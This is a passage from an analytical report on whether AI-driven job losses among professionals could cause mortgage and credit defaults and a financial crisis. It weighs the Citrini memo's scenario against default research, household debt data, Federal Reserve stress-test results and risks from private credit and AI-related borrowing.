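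Inflation has been reducing the real debt burden for years, the reverse of what Fisher described. Consumer prices rose by 22.0% over the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). A $240,000 debt from October 2021, with none of it repaid, is now worth about $197,000 at 2021 prices. China's deflation has ended, though homes there are still losing value.

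Inflation does not help workers repay their debts once their pay has stopped. The evidence on prices therefore counts strongly against debt deflation as Fisher meant it, but only weakly against a wave of defaults caused by lost wages.

### Do the top 10% really do half the spending?

A small number of layoffs could reduce spending a lot if they hit the people who spend the most. Citrini Research relies on the claim that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. In the best-known estimate, Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics put the share at 49.7% in early 2025, up from about 36% three decades earlier. These households make about $250,000 a year or more.

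Zandi estimated these households' spending by subtracting their saving from their income, using Federal Reserve data on income and wealth. Saving by the rich is hard to measure, and any error in it becomes an error in the spending estimate. In the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, households report their spending directly. The top tenth account for a little under a quarter of spending in that survey, and the top fifth for roughly 39%. These shares are probably too low, because rich households are harder to recruit and tend to leave out some of their spending. The true share is probably between Zandi's estimate and the survey's.

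Suppose 5% of the households in the top tenth lose so much income that they halve their spending. Total consumer spending then falls by about 1.3% if the top tenth accounts for half of it, and by about 0.6% if the top tenth accounts for a quarter. Either drop would be noticeable, and the larger one would be enough to turn a weak year into a recession, especially once the businesses that lost sales cut jobs too.

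Citrini's estimate that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4% is harder to defend. Even if white-collar families did all of that spending, and the 2% who lost their jobs stopped it completely, spending would fall by only 2%, unless the people laid off had been spending much more than their colleagues. The rest of the fall would have to come from further layoffs or from families who still had their pay but were afraid of losing it. That could happen, but the estimate would then depend mostly on how frightened people become.

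Some high earners are professionals with large mortgages, but others own businesses, live on investments or have retired, and many of these would gain if companies replaced staff with AI. Their spending depends more on share prices than on the job market. A fall in AI-related shares could therefore cut spending by the top tenth even without layoffs, and mass layoffs that raised profits might cut it less than the memo assumes.

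### How much pay a layoff costs

People who do lose good jobs usually earn much less for years afterward. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) compared long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling companies in the early 1980s with similar workers who kept their jobs. Several years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less than expected, even though most had found other work.

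*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, used national records to estimate how much pay men lost over 20 years after a mass layoff, giving less weight to later years. The men had worked for a large employer for at least three years before the layoff. They lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

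For a household that takes home $80,000 from one job, 1.4 years of pay is $112,000 and 2.8 years is $224,000, nearly as much as its $240,000 mortgage. A lasting 25% pay cut would leave it with $60,000 a year. In the earlier example, a cut of about 19.5% was enough to leave it unable to cover even the mortgage interest after paying for essentials. So an ordinary displacement, much milder than the 75% cut Citrini's product manager took, could make the loan unsafe unless the household had savings or a second earner.

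The results by unemployment rate also help explain why simultaneous layoffs could do more harm than isolated ones. A professional who loses a job today enters a market with slightly more openings than unemployed people. If thousands of employers cut the same kinds of jobs at once, each person laid off would face more competition and a larger loss. These studies cover past layoffs, many in manufacturing. Office workers might recover faster because they can change industries more easily, or more slowly if AI had reduced the value of their skills at every employer.

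### Checking the scenario's dates

The Citrini memo dated some of its events, and the 2026 dates have now passed. In the memo, US job openings fell below 5.5 million in October. The actual number was 7.739 million, the highest since May 2024. Even if some of those openings were for jobs that employers didn't intend to fill, almost 30% would have to be for the memo to be right. The memo was also wrong about the direction, because openings have risen from a low of 4.0% of jobs in December 2025 to 4.6%.

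The memo also included a boom in shares before the crash. In its scenario for late 2026, the S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, passes 30,000, according to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026). The Nasdaq did rise to a record in October, the month the S&P 500 peaks in the memo, but that record was only roughly 27,600. This figure is calculated from The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), which reported that the index had dropped to 24,315 by November 5, about 12% below the record.

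The memo was closer on the general shape of the boom, with fast growth, heavy AI investment and weak real wages. But real wages are weak largely because gasoline is expensive, whereas in the memo they are weak because professionals lose their jobs to AI and take worse-paid ones. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the fall in shares partly to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, while in the memo shares fall because AI pays off so well for the companies using it that their customers run out of money.

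## Could displaced workers keep paying their debts?

American households owed a record $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, but they were much better able to pay than before the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve's debt service ratio, which divides required debt payments by after-tax income, was about 11% in 2025, compared with almost 16% at the end of 2007. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks the debts through credit reports. Its latest totals appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026):

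| Type of debt | Balance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13,374bn | 70% |
| Car loans | $1,734bn | 9% |
| Student loans | $1,656bn | 9% |
| Credit cards | $1,285bn | 7% |
| Home equity lines of credit | $481bn | 3% |
| Other | about $575bn | 3% |

Total debt grew by $520 billion, or 2.8%, in a year. Total private-sector pay grew by about 4.5% over nearly the same period, so debt fell relative to pay. Mortgage debt rose by $257 billion in the third quarter, but about half of that increase came from loans that had temporarily dropped out of credit reports when a new company took over collecting the payments.

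The share of household debt in arrears rose from 4.7% in the second quarter to about 5% in the third (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*). The third-quarter share is about the same as before the pandemic and far below the peak of almost 12% after the 2008 crisis. Student loans are in the worst state, with 10.9% of balances more than 90 days late. About 55,000 people had a new foreclosure on their credit reports in the second quarter (New York Fed, 2026, *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit*). Foreclosures rose in the third quarter but stayed below their pre-pandemic level (McBride, 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*).

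Credit reports do not reliably record borrowers' occupations, so these figures can't show whether people in AI-exposed jobs are falling behind. The nearest evidence is geographic, and it suggests that well-paid professionals are not the main group in trouble. KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025* reported that mortgage arrears worsened in late 2025 mainly in lower-income areas, especially those with weakening job markets. Arrears also grew where house prices were falling. On credit cards, the gap between rich and poor neighborhoods has been widening, according to *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026). In the Citrini memo, by contrast, trouble starts among professionals in San Francisco and Seattle.

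### What protects a borrower who loses pay

McBride found that most recent mortgages went to people with credit scores above 760, and almost none went to people below 620. Lenders were much less careful from 2003 to 2006. But a credit score mostly reflects how reliably someone has paid in the past. An accountant who has never missed a payment has an excellent score, whether or not their job will exist in five years. High scores make it less likely that lenders have already lent to people who can't pay, which was a large part of the problem in 2008, but they offer much less protection against a new kind of job loss.

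Savings help for a while. In the earlier example, a household takes home $80,000, needs $50,000 for essentials and pays $20,000 toward its $240,000 mortgage. Suppose it cuts all its other spending as soon as it loses pay. Leaving out unemployment benefits, its savings would last this long:

| Pay lost | Yearly shortfall | $10,000 of savings lasts | $40,000 of savings lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10,000 | 12 months | 4 years |
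| 50% | $30,000 | 4 months | 16 months |
| All | $70,000 | Less than 2 months | 7 months |

A family with $40,000 in savings could get through an ordinary job search. It could also live with a lasting 25% pay cut for years before the money ran out. The national saving rate fell from 6.2% of after-tax income in early 2024 to 4.0% in early 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mortgage Originations Hit $524 Billion but Credit Scores Tell The Story* (2026). At 4%, this family would need about three years to save $10,000.

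Home equity is a much bigger reserve for most owners. In November 2025 Donghoon Lee of the New York Fed credited low mortgage arrears to "ample home equity and tight underwriting standards" (quoted in Calculated Risk, 2025, *NY Fed Q3 Report*). An owner can sell the house to repay the loan, or borrow against the equity. But selling takes months, and lenders seldom offer new loans to people without a wage. Owners who opened a home equity line of credit while employed can draw on it after a layoff, unless the lender freezes it.

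Most American mortgages also have a fixed interest rate for up to 30 years. Many owners borrowed when rates were very low and still have what Yahoo Finance's *Americans Fall Further Behind On Debts, New York Fed Finds* described as "low, locked-in monthly payments". Rising rates don't increase these borrowers' mortgage payments, though their property taxes and insurance can still go up.

### Fixed rates can also get in the way

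Borrowers elsewhere have less certainty about their future rates. Most British borrowers fix their rate for two or five years, and Canadians typically for five years or less. Most Australians have variable rates. For them, the effect of displacement would depend a good deal on how interest rates moved at the same time.

Suppose the household with the $240,000 mortgage pays 6% interest and takes a lasting 25% pay cut, which leaves it $10,000 a year short. If the central bank responds to layoffs by cutting rates and the household has a variable-rate mortgage that drops to 4%, it saves about $4,800 a year in interest, almost half the shortfall. A British or Canadian borrower with a fixed rate would get the same relief when the current fixed period ends. An American would have to refinance, which means taking out a new loan to repay the old one, and the new lender would ask for proof of income.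 Many Americans already pay less than 4%, so the cut would do nothing for them.

If rates rise to 8% instead, the variable-rate family's shortfall grows to $14,800, while the American's stays at $10,000. Fixed rates are therefore best for borrowers when unemployment and inflation occur together, as Richard Murphy predicts, and worst in a slump that leads to deep rate cuts. They have another drawback for displaced workers, because an owner with a 3% mortgage who moves to a city with more jobs has to give up that loan and borrow at today's rate.

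### Why people stop paying

Economists have three main explanations for mortgage default. In strategic default, owners who could still pay stop because they are underwater, meaning they owe more than the home is worth. In cash-flow default, a financial shock alone is enough to make a household default. The double-trigger theory says default requires both a financial shock and an underwater loan, since an owner who loses a job but still has equity could sell the house and repay the loan.

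If borrowers default only when they have lost income and also owe more than their home is worth, then until house prices fall a long way, lenders face fairly little risk from AI-displaced professionals with plenty of home equity. If lost income alone is enough, defaults can start while house prices are still high.

*Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) provides the best evidence. It links mortgage records to checking accounts for 3.2 million borrowers at Chase, a large US bank, between 2007 and 2015. Earlier researchers usually had to guess a borrower's income from local unemployment rates, so lost income looked less important than it was, and many concluded that 30% to 70% of defaults were strategic.

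Ganong and Noel used owners who were not underwater as a benchmark. Since these owners had no reason to walk away, something else must have gone wrong if they missed three payments. In the year before default, their monthly income fell by an average of 92.8% of a mortgage payment. For underwater borrowers who defaulted, the fall was 87.1%. Among all underwater borrowers, including those who kept paying, income fell by only 0.9%. If every underwater default were strategic, defaulters' income should have changed as little as everyone else's, and if none were, it should have fallen as much as the benchmark. The actual figure was most of the way to the benchmark:

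(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 94%

So about 94% of underwater defaults needed some misfortune besides the fall in the home's value, and only 6% were purely strategic.

They then compared cities where house prices swing a lot with cities where they don't, and estimated that being underwater raises the default rate by 43%. So out of every 143 defaults by underwater borrowers, 100 (70%) would have happened anyway. Another 24% needed both triggers.

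These percentages apply only to underwater borrowers, and the misfortunes include illness, divorce and unexpected bills as well as lost pay, so the study doesn't show that job loss alone causes 70% of all defaults. The 70% is also less certain than the 94%. An experiment with an unusual kind of adjustable-rate loan implies that being underwater was necessary for about half of defaults, while Ganong and Noel estimate 11% to 14% for retirees. Low (2022), using a survey designed for the purpose, also found that shocks to a household's cash trigger nearly all defaults.

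Home equity does less to prevent missed payments than the double-trigger theory implies, because it does little to help an owner make the next payment if they can't quickly turn it into cash. Even in the years after the housing crash, Ganong and Noel's sample had 86,693 defaults by owners with equity and 52,519 by underwater owners. Six months before defaulting, both groups had an average of less than $1,800 in the bank, not much more than one monthly payment.

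Owners with equity who defaulted had first lost about $1,060 a month, roughly a quarter of their income. That is close to the lasting 25% loss that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found among displaced workers in Pennsylvania. An ordinary displacement is therefore big enough to cause default in at least some households. It is harder to say how many, because Ganong and Noel started with people who defaulted and looked back at their incomes. If 1,000 people lost a quarter of their pay and 950 of them kept up their mortgages, only the other 50 would appear in the sample.

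People also try hard to keep their homes. Ganong and Noel attribute only about 11% to 13% of defaults to negative equity alone, even when borrowers owed more than twice what their house was worth. They estimate that borrowers find defaulting as bad as a permanent 25% cut in consumption. Many displaced workers would probably cut almost all other spending before missing a mortgage payment, as the families in the Citrini memo do.

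### How household debt deepens a slump

The 2008 crisis showed how much damage cuts in household spending can do. House prices fell much further in some parts of the United States than in others, so economists could compare how spending changed across areas. Mian, Rao and Sufi (2013), in *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump*, found that people cut their spending by an average of 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lost. The cut was larger in zip codes where households were poorer or had more debt. Americans lost $9.1 trillion on housing, so those averages imply that spending fell by roughly $450 billion to $640 billion.

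In *What Explains the 2007-2009 Drop in Employment?*, Mian and Sufi separated businesses that depend on local customers, such as restaurants and shops, from those that sell nationally, such as most factories. Where households lost more housing wealth, local businesses cut more jobs. Tighter lending to firms and exposure to the construction industry did not explain the pattern. Businesses that sold nationally could have hired the people laid off, but they did not expand significantly in the worst-hit counties. Displaced professionals could also struggle to find other work if their spending cuts cost local shops and restaurants jobs.

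Other economists think debt itself mattered less. Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Giovanni Violante also found that spending fell with house prices, but household debt had little separate effect once they accounted for the fall in prices, according to Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?*. Their data covered purchases such as groceries and cleaning supplies. Families in debt usually put off buying a car before they cut back on food, so these data may miss the effect of debt. Still, if Kaplan and colleagues are right, economists should worry more about what AI does to house prices in cities where professionals live than about how much those professionals owe.

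Evidence from other countries suggests that heavy household borrowing is a warning sign. Mian, Sufi and Verner (2015) studied 30 mostly advanced economies from 1960 to 2012 in *Household Debt and Business Cycles Worldwide*. When household debt rose by 6.2 percentage points of GDP over three years, a large but not extreme amount, GDP three years later tended to be 2.1% lower than it would otherwise have been. In a later draft (2016), they reported that unemployment also rose and that professional forecasters were regularly too optimistic at the end of these debt booms. The booms tended to start when lenders charged unusually little extra for mortgages, which suggests that eager lenders were part of the cause.

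The United States does not have this warning sign. Its household debt grew by 2.8% over the past year, more slowly than GDP before adjusting for inflation, so the ratio of debt to GDP has been falling. A drop in incomes could raise the ratio again, but the study examined borrowing booms, so its estimates may not apply to that case.

None of this requires falling consumer prices. Prices were rising in most of the countries and years that Mian, Sufi and Verner studied, and American consumer prices barely fell during the 2008 crisis. Households cut back because their homes lost value, their incomes dropped or lenders turned them away. The cross-country effect was stronger when interest rates were near zero or the exchange rate could not adjust freely, much as Eggertsson and Krugman's model predicts.

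### What mortgage lenders might lose

A rough stress test shows how large the losses could be. Take $13 trillion of mortgages and multiply by the share that displaced borrowers owe, the share of those loans that default, and the part of each defaulted loan that the lender never recovers. These inputs are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Case | Owed by displaced borrowers | Default | Lost on each default | Total loss |
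|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 30% | 25% | $49bn |
| More displacement | 20% | 30% | 25% | $195bn |
| More default | 5% | 50% | 25% | $81bn |
| Bigger loss per loan | 5% | 30% | 40% | $78bn |
| Severe | 20% | 50% | 40% | $520bn |

Losses are 0.4% of all mortgage debt in the mild case and 4% in the severe case. The loss is the product of the three inputs, so doubling any of them doubles it. Displacement matters most because its plausible range is much wider than the others'. Raising displacement from 5% to 20% quadruples the loss, while the changes in the other two inputs each multiply it by about 1.6.

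Measured displacement is currently well below even the mild case. The largest job loss Meng and Chen considered was 2.2%, and the unemployment rate is 4.0%. If unemployment rose to the Citrini memo's 10.2%, about 6% of the labor force would be newly unemployed. Professionals have larger mortgages than most people, so if the newly unemployed owed twice the average, they would hold about 12% of mortgage debt. The share would reach 20% only if it also included many people who had found new work at much lower pay. Some households would have a second earner, which makes default less likely.

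In the severe case, 10% of all mortgage debt defaults. That is somewhat worse than the peak in early 2010, when about 9% of mortgage balances were at least 90 days late after reckless lending, a housing crash and unemployment of almost 10%. However, more loans defaulted over the whole crisis than were late at any one time. In the mild case, only 1.5% of mortgage debt defaults. Some of those borrowers would catch up or sell their homes, and others might get easier terms from their lenders, so lenders would lose money on only some of the loans.

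The loss on each loan depends mainly on home equity. Suppose a lender forecloses on a house that was worth $300,000. The forced sale brings in 20% less than the market price, and legal fees, repairs and selling costs take 10% of the proceeds.

| Change in house prices | Lender receives | Loss on a $240,000 loan | Loss on a $150,000 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $216,000 | 10% | None |
| −10% | $194,400 | 19% | None |
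| −20% | $172,800 | 28% | None |
| −30% | $151,200 | 37% | None |

On these assumptions, a 25% loss on the larger loan requires house prices to fall by about 17%, and a 40% loss requires a fall of about a third, roughly as bad as in the worst years after 2006. The smaller loan is safe in every row. Many Americans bought or refinanced years ago and owe less than half of what their home is worth, so an average loss of 25% would require either a severe housing crash or defaults mostly by recent buyers. Home equity does a lot to protect lenders, even though it may not stop displaced workers from missing payments.

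The inputs would probably rise together. If many professionals in one city lost their pay, house prices there would tend to fall. Lower prices would increase the loss on each foreclosure and, by Ganong and Noel's estimate, raise the default rate among underwater owners by 43%. A severe case is therefore more plausible than if the inputs varied independently, though it would still require displacement far beyond anything in the data.

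Credit card losses could be large relative to the amount owed, because card lenders have no house to sell when a borrower defaults. If displaced borrowers owed 5% of card debt and defaulted on 30% of their share, and lenders lost 90% of the defaulted amount, the loss would be about $17 billion. That is more than a third of the mortgage loss in the mild case, even though card debt is only a tenth the size of mortgage debt.

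Displaced workers who keep paying their mortgages would also hurt the economy, because they would have to cut other spending. In the mild case, displaced workers owe $650 billion on 2.7 million mortgages of $240,000 each, and about 1.9 million of these households stay current. If each of those 1.9 million had lost $20,000 a year in pay and had no savings left, together they would have to spend $38 billion less a year. Lenders would lose nothing on their mortgages, but shops and other businesses would lose nearly as much in sales each year as lenders lost on all the defaults.

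## Would lenders' losses become a credit crisis?

The damage from defaults spreads beyond the lender if it then refuses loans to customers who could repay, as in Bernanke's account of the Great Depression. A lender might do this because losses have used up too much of its own money, or because its funders want their money back. Banks, mortgage agencies, private credit funds and life insurers differ greatly in how exposed they are to either problem.

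### Who loses when a mortgage fails

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the US government has controlled since 2008, guarantee roughly half of the country's mortgage debt. They bundle loans into bonds, and if a homeowner stops paying, they pay the bondholders instead. The bondholders can sell to other investors but can't demand their money back early, so the two companies don't face the kind of run that can make a bank fail.

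In autumn 2025 the agencies had about $170 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The Treasury had promised about $250 billion more if they needed it. If the agencies bore half of the $520 billion loss in the severe mortgage case, they would use up all their capital and about $90 billion of the Treasury's money. That would not by itself stop them from backing new mortgages, but they might demand larger down payments or better evidence that a borrower's job will last. Stricter terms would shut out some buyers and push house prices down.

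The companies that collect mortgage payments are more fragile. They often have to keep paying bondholders for several months after a homeowner stops paying, and recover the money only later. Nonbank firms do more than half of this work. These firms have no deposits and rely on credit lines that banks can cut, so widespread missed payments could leave them short of cash long before anyone lost money on a foreclosure.

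Displaced professionals are more likely than most borrowers to owe their mortgage to a bank. Fannie and Freddie can't back loans above a size limit, which in 2026 is about $830,000 in most of the country and $1.25 million in the most expensive areas. Banks keep many of the larger loans.

### How banks did in the Federal Reserve's test

Every year the Federal Reserve estimates what a deep recession would do to large banks. The conditions that the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed this year are about as bad as those in the Citrini memo, or worse:

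| | Federal Reserve's test | Citrini memo |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises to 10% | Rises to 10.2% |
| House prices | Down 30% nationally | Down 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle |
| Share prices | Down 58% | Down 38%, and about 57% if mortgages crack |
| Real GDP | Down 4.6% | Recession of unstated depth |

In the test, the 32 banks lose $708 billion over nine quarters but earn $719 billion before those losses, so they roughly break even. The main measure of their strength is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which divides shareholders' money by the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily. The ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2% because banks recognize losses early and earn the income gradually, and then it recovers to 12.7%. At the low point, the banks together could lose roughly another $840 billion before reaching the legal minimum of 4.5%.

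The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects far smaller losses on first mortgages ($22.5 billion, or 1.5% of the amount lent) than on credit cards ($203 billion, or 17.1%). These rates imply that the 32 banks tested hold about $1.5 trillion of first mortgages, a ninth of the US total, and about $1.2 trillion of card debt, most of the US total. If displaced families ran up credit card debt to keep paying the mortgage, as in the memo, banks would see the trouble first in their card business.

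Some banks are weaker than the average. Over the nine quarters, 17 of the 32 banks lose money before tax. Capital One, a big credit card lender, loses $13.9 billion, and First Citizens' capital ratio drops to 6.7%.

### What the test leaves out

The biggest omission is a permanent loss of income among people with good credit. The Federal Reserve bases its loss rates partly on how each kind of loan has performed. Borrowers with excellent credit have rarely defaulted, but few have permanently lost most of their income.

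The unemployment rate is also a poor guide to this kind of loss. The memo's product manager, who now drives for Uber, counts as employed, so a model that estimates defaults from the unemployment rate would miss people like her.

The defaults could also come too late to be included in the test. In the earlier example, a household with $40,000 in savings could withstand a lasting 25% pay cut for four years. The test covers only two and a quarter years, and the banks have nearly recovered by the end of it.

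One can get a rough idea of how much this matters by adding further losses at the low point. The calculation ignores tax relief and assumes that the banks can't earn anything extra to make up for the losses:

| Change to the test | Extra loss | Lowest capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.2% |
| Mortgage losses of 4% instead of 1.5% | $38bn | 10.9% |
| Card losses double | $203bn | 9.6% |
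| Both of these | $241bn | 9.3% |
| Losses on all loans double | $625bn | 6.2% |

Banks could easily absorb the 4% mortgage loss from the severe case. They would be in serious trouble only if losses doubled on nearly everything, including business and commercial property loans. Their capital ratio would then be 6.2%, which is above the legal minimum but below the 7% that large banks generally need to pay dividends freely, and many would be trying hard to rebuild their capital.

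Job losses from AI might cause smaller losses on business loans than an ordinary recession would. Banks lose $158 billion on business loans in the test, but companies that have cut their wage bills might find it easier to repay. Restaurants, shops and owners of office buildings would probably find it harder, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right, the savings would not last once enough companies had automated.

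The test also assumes that banks keep lending, and their risk-weighted assets barely change, from $12.58 trillion to $12.54 trillion. The result shows that banks would have enough capital to keep lending through such a recession, but they might not choose to. A bank that wanted to restore its ratio from 11.2% to 12.8% without raising money or waiting for profits would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets by an eighth. If all 32 banks did so, the reduction would total about $1.6 trillion, more than twice their losses. Some of the borrowers they turned away would then cut spending or jobs, and the test does not add these effects to its initial recession.

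Depositors are another risk because they can withdraw at any time, although federal insurance up to $250,000 gives most households no reason to. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, most of whom had far more than that on deposit, tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day after the bank lost money on safe government-backed bonds. A bank that can absorb its losses on paper may still fail if its large depositors doubt that it can and withdraw their money.

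Banks elsewhere look less secure. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that in the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) global stress test, banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up below regulatory limits, compared with 18% a year earlier. The IMF used a different scenario, so its result doesn't contradict the American one, but the American result does not prove that banks in general are safe.

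### Private credit and the insurers behind it

The Citrini memo puts private credit at more than $2.5 trillion, though counts that include only loan funds are lower. Software companies are among the biggest borrowers, with perhaps a fifth of the loans, and in the memo's scenario customers cancel their software subscriptions.

Suppose software companies owe $500 billion, half of that defaults, and lenders lose 42 cents on the dollar, as on the memo's Zendesk loan. The resulting $105 billion loss would hurt investors in the funds, but it is only about a seventh of what the 32 banks lose in the Federal Reserve's test.

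Default rates in private credit are hard to interpret. A company that can't pay its interest often agrees with its lender to add the unpaid amount to the loan, and only some analysts count this as a default. Largely for this reason, published default rates for 2025 ranged from about 2% to about 5%. A low rate may mean that borrowers are healthy or that lenders are giving struggling ones more time. If a software company has permanently lost its customers to AI, giving it more time mostly delays the lender's loss.

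Most investors in private credit can't withdraw their money for years, but some newer funds for wealthy individuals allow withdrawals every quarter, typically up to 5% of the fund in total. If requests exceed the limit, investors have to queue. The limit protects the fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but a long queue can scare off new investors, leaving the fund with less to lend.

Funds can also run short of cash because many have promised to lend to companies on demand. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that if credit became scarce, companies might all claim these loans while the funds were short of money themselves, leaving less for the companies that most need it. Banks lend to many of these funds, and the IMF finds that weaker banks' links with non-bank lenders are growing.

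Life insurers buy private credit because they won't have to pay most of their policyholders for decades. A policyholder who cancels early usually pays a penalty, which discourages runs but does not rule them out. In 2023 Italian regulators froze withdrawals at Eurovita, a life insurer owned by a private equity firm, after rising interest rates hurt its finances.

Insurers have much less capital relative to their assets than private credit funds do. An insurer might have $100 billion of assets, $92 billion of obligations to policyholders and $8 billion of capital. If a fifth of its assets are in private credit and these lose 10% of their value, it loses $2 billion, a quarter of its capital. It can still pay every policyholder, but it would probably stop buying new loans for a while, because it has less capital and regulators require more capital against loans whose credit ratings have fallen.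 Companies that depend on private credit would then find it harder to borrow, even if no policyholder had withdrawn any money.

### When AI's own debts fail

Lenders also face losses if AI earns less than the companies building it expect. The borrowers struggling to repay would then be data-center owners, AI developers and their suppliers, not displaced workers or software companies.

This debt is growing quickly. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers, the big technology companies that run the largest data centers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. This is more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported on October 1 that the Bank had flagged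 about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far in 2026, which presumably includes other borrowers.

The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, so many of them could repay their bonds even if AI disappointed. The circular deals are more worrying. In these, a chipmaker or cloud company finances an AI developer that promises to buy its products. The IMF looked at 14 such deals since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If one developer got into trouble, its suppliers would lose expected sales just as their investment in it lost value, and the debts behind the deals would be less likely to be repaid. If developers bought only half of what they promised, the resulting $700 billion of revenue would slightly exceed the debt, but suppliers would first have to pay for making the chips and running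 the data centers.

Markets had a milder episode of this kind in October and November 2026, when AI-related shares fell sharply and the Nasdaq dropped about 12% from its record. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, links the volatility partly to doubts about how much AI investment will earn, but finds that it spread little between markets. This offers little reassurance, because a 12% fall is about a fifth of the one in the Federal Reserve's test, and share prices can fall without anyone defaulting. The Bank still considered shares expensive by some measures after the fall, according to 信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

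### Which official warnings mention jobs

Official warnings about AI and financial stability are mostly about the risk that AI investment will disappoint. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compared the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com boom. Fortune (2026) noted that all three ended in recession. The key takeaways of *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the BIS's annual report, include persistent inflation, weak public finances and doubts about whether AI investment can last, but not job losses.

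Vamvakidis and Wu's summary of the IMF's October report names three risks: a fall in AI-related asset prices, a jump in government borrowing costs, and cyberattacks. It does not mention job losses. According to the report, none of the three would necessarily threaten the financial system alone. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026) says they could do so if heavy borrowing or concentrated holdings amplified them, which would impair the supply of credit.

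The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned in its November report that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The report also discusses pressure on households, but its summary attributes this to higher interest rates and living costs. Mortgage payments may rise for about 6.5 million British households over the next three years, typically by £100 a month, which would leave them with less to spare if they then lost their jobs to AI.

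*ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026) describes a November 16 speech by Boris Vujčić, Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB), listed as *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (ECB, 2026). In Colliander's account, Vujčić was no longer mainly worried about overpriced shares. AI companies are increasingly raising money by borrowing, and private credit and investment funds are taking on more of the risk. If investors rushed to withdraw from those funds, the funds would have to sell into a falling market. Vujčić considered banks well capitalized and profitable but saw a more mixed picture among non-banks. The account includes nothing about job losses.

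The ECB comes closest to the displacement question in its full *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published two days later. One section covers how weaker demand for labor and higher energy costs could strain vulnerable households, and a separate feature covers what AI adoption in the wider economy means for financial stability. But the title of the household section does not attribute the weaker demand to AI.

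This silence is only weak evidence that displacement is harmless to lenders, because supervisors can count bonds that companies have already sold but not the job losses in the memo, which have not happened. Still, anyone who cites these warnings in support of the memo is citing warnings about a different danger, and in some ways the opposite one.

### Could both happen together?

Both could happen at once in a price war, where AI replaces many workers but earns its builders too little to repay their debts. An employer that replaces an accountant with a cheap model saves the same salary whether or not the owner of an expensive data center can repay its lenders. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reported that the ECB's review lists competition from cheaper AI models among the developments that could disappoint investors.

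The two could also come one after the other. If the investment boom collapsed first, the collapse would cause a recession. Companies short of money might then automate more with existing AI, and chips from failed data centers would be cheap. People who lost their jobs at that point would be looking for work during a recession, and workers laid off in past recessions have lost about twice as much pay as those laid off in good times.

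Private credit funds could lose money in both cases, because they lend to software companies and increasingly to data centers. Suppose a fund gets half its money from investors and borrows the other half from a bank. It has lent $1 billion, including $250 million to software companies and $150 million to data centers. The bank doesn't allow the fund to owe it more than the investors' stake is worth. If AI replaces the software, half of the software loans default and the fund loses 42% of the defaulted amount. If AI investment disappoints, half of the data-center loans default and the fund loses 60% of the defaulted amount, because old chips are poor collateral.

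| | Loss on loans | Loss to investors | Loans left after repaying the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the software | $52.5m | 10.5% | $895m |
| AI investment disappoints | $45m | 9% | $910m |
| Both | $97.5m | 19.5% | $805m |

For every dollar it loses, the fund has to sell another dollar of loans to satisfy the bank, so its lending shrinks by twice the loss. It must sell whatever it can, probably including sound loans to companies that have nothing to do with AI. If many funds sold at once, prices would fall and they would have to sell more. Vamvakidis and Wu see a similar danger among insurers and pension funds, which increasingly rely on the same few asset managers and so might all sell at the same time.

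## What central banks could do

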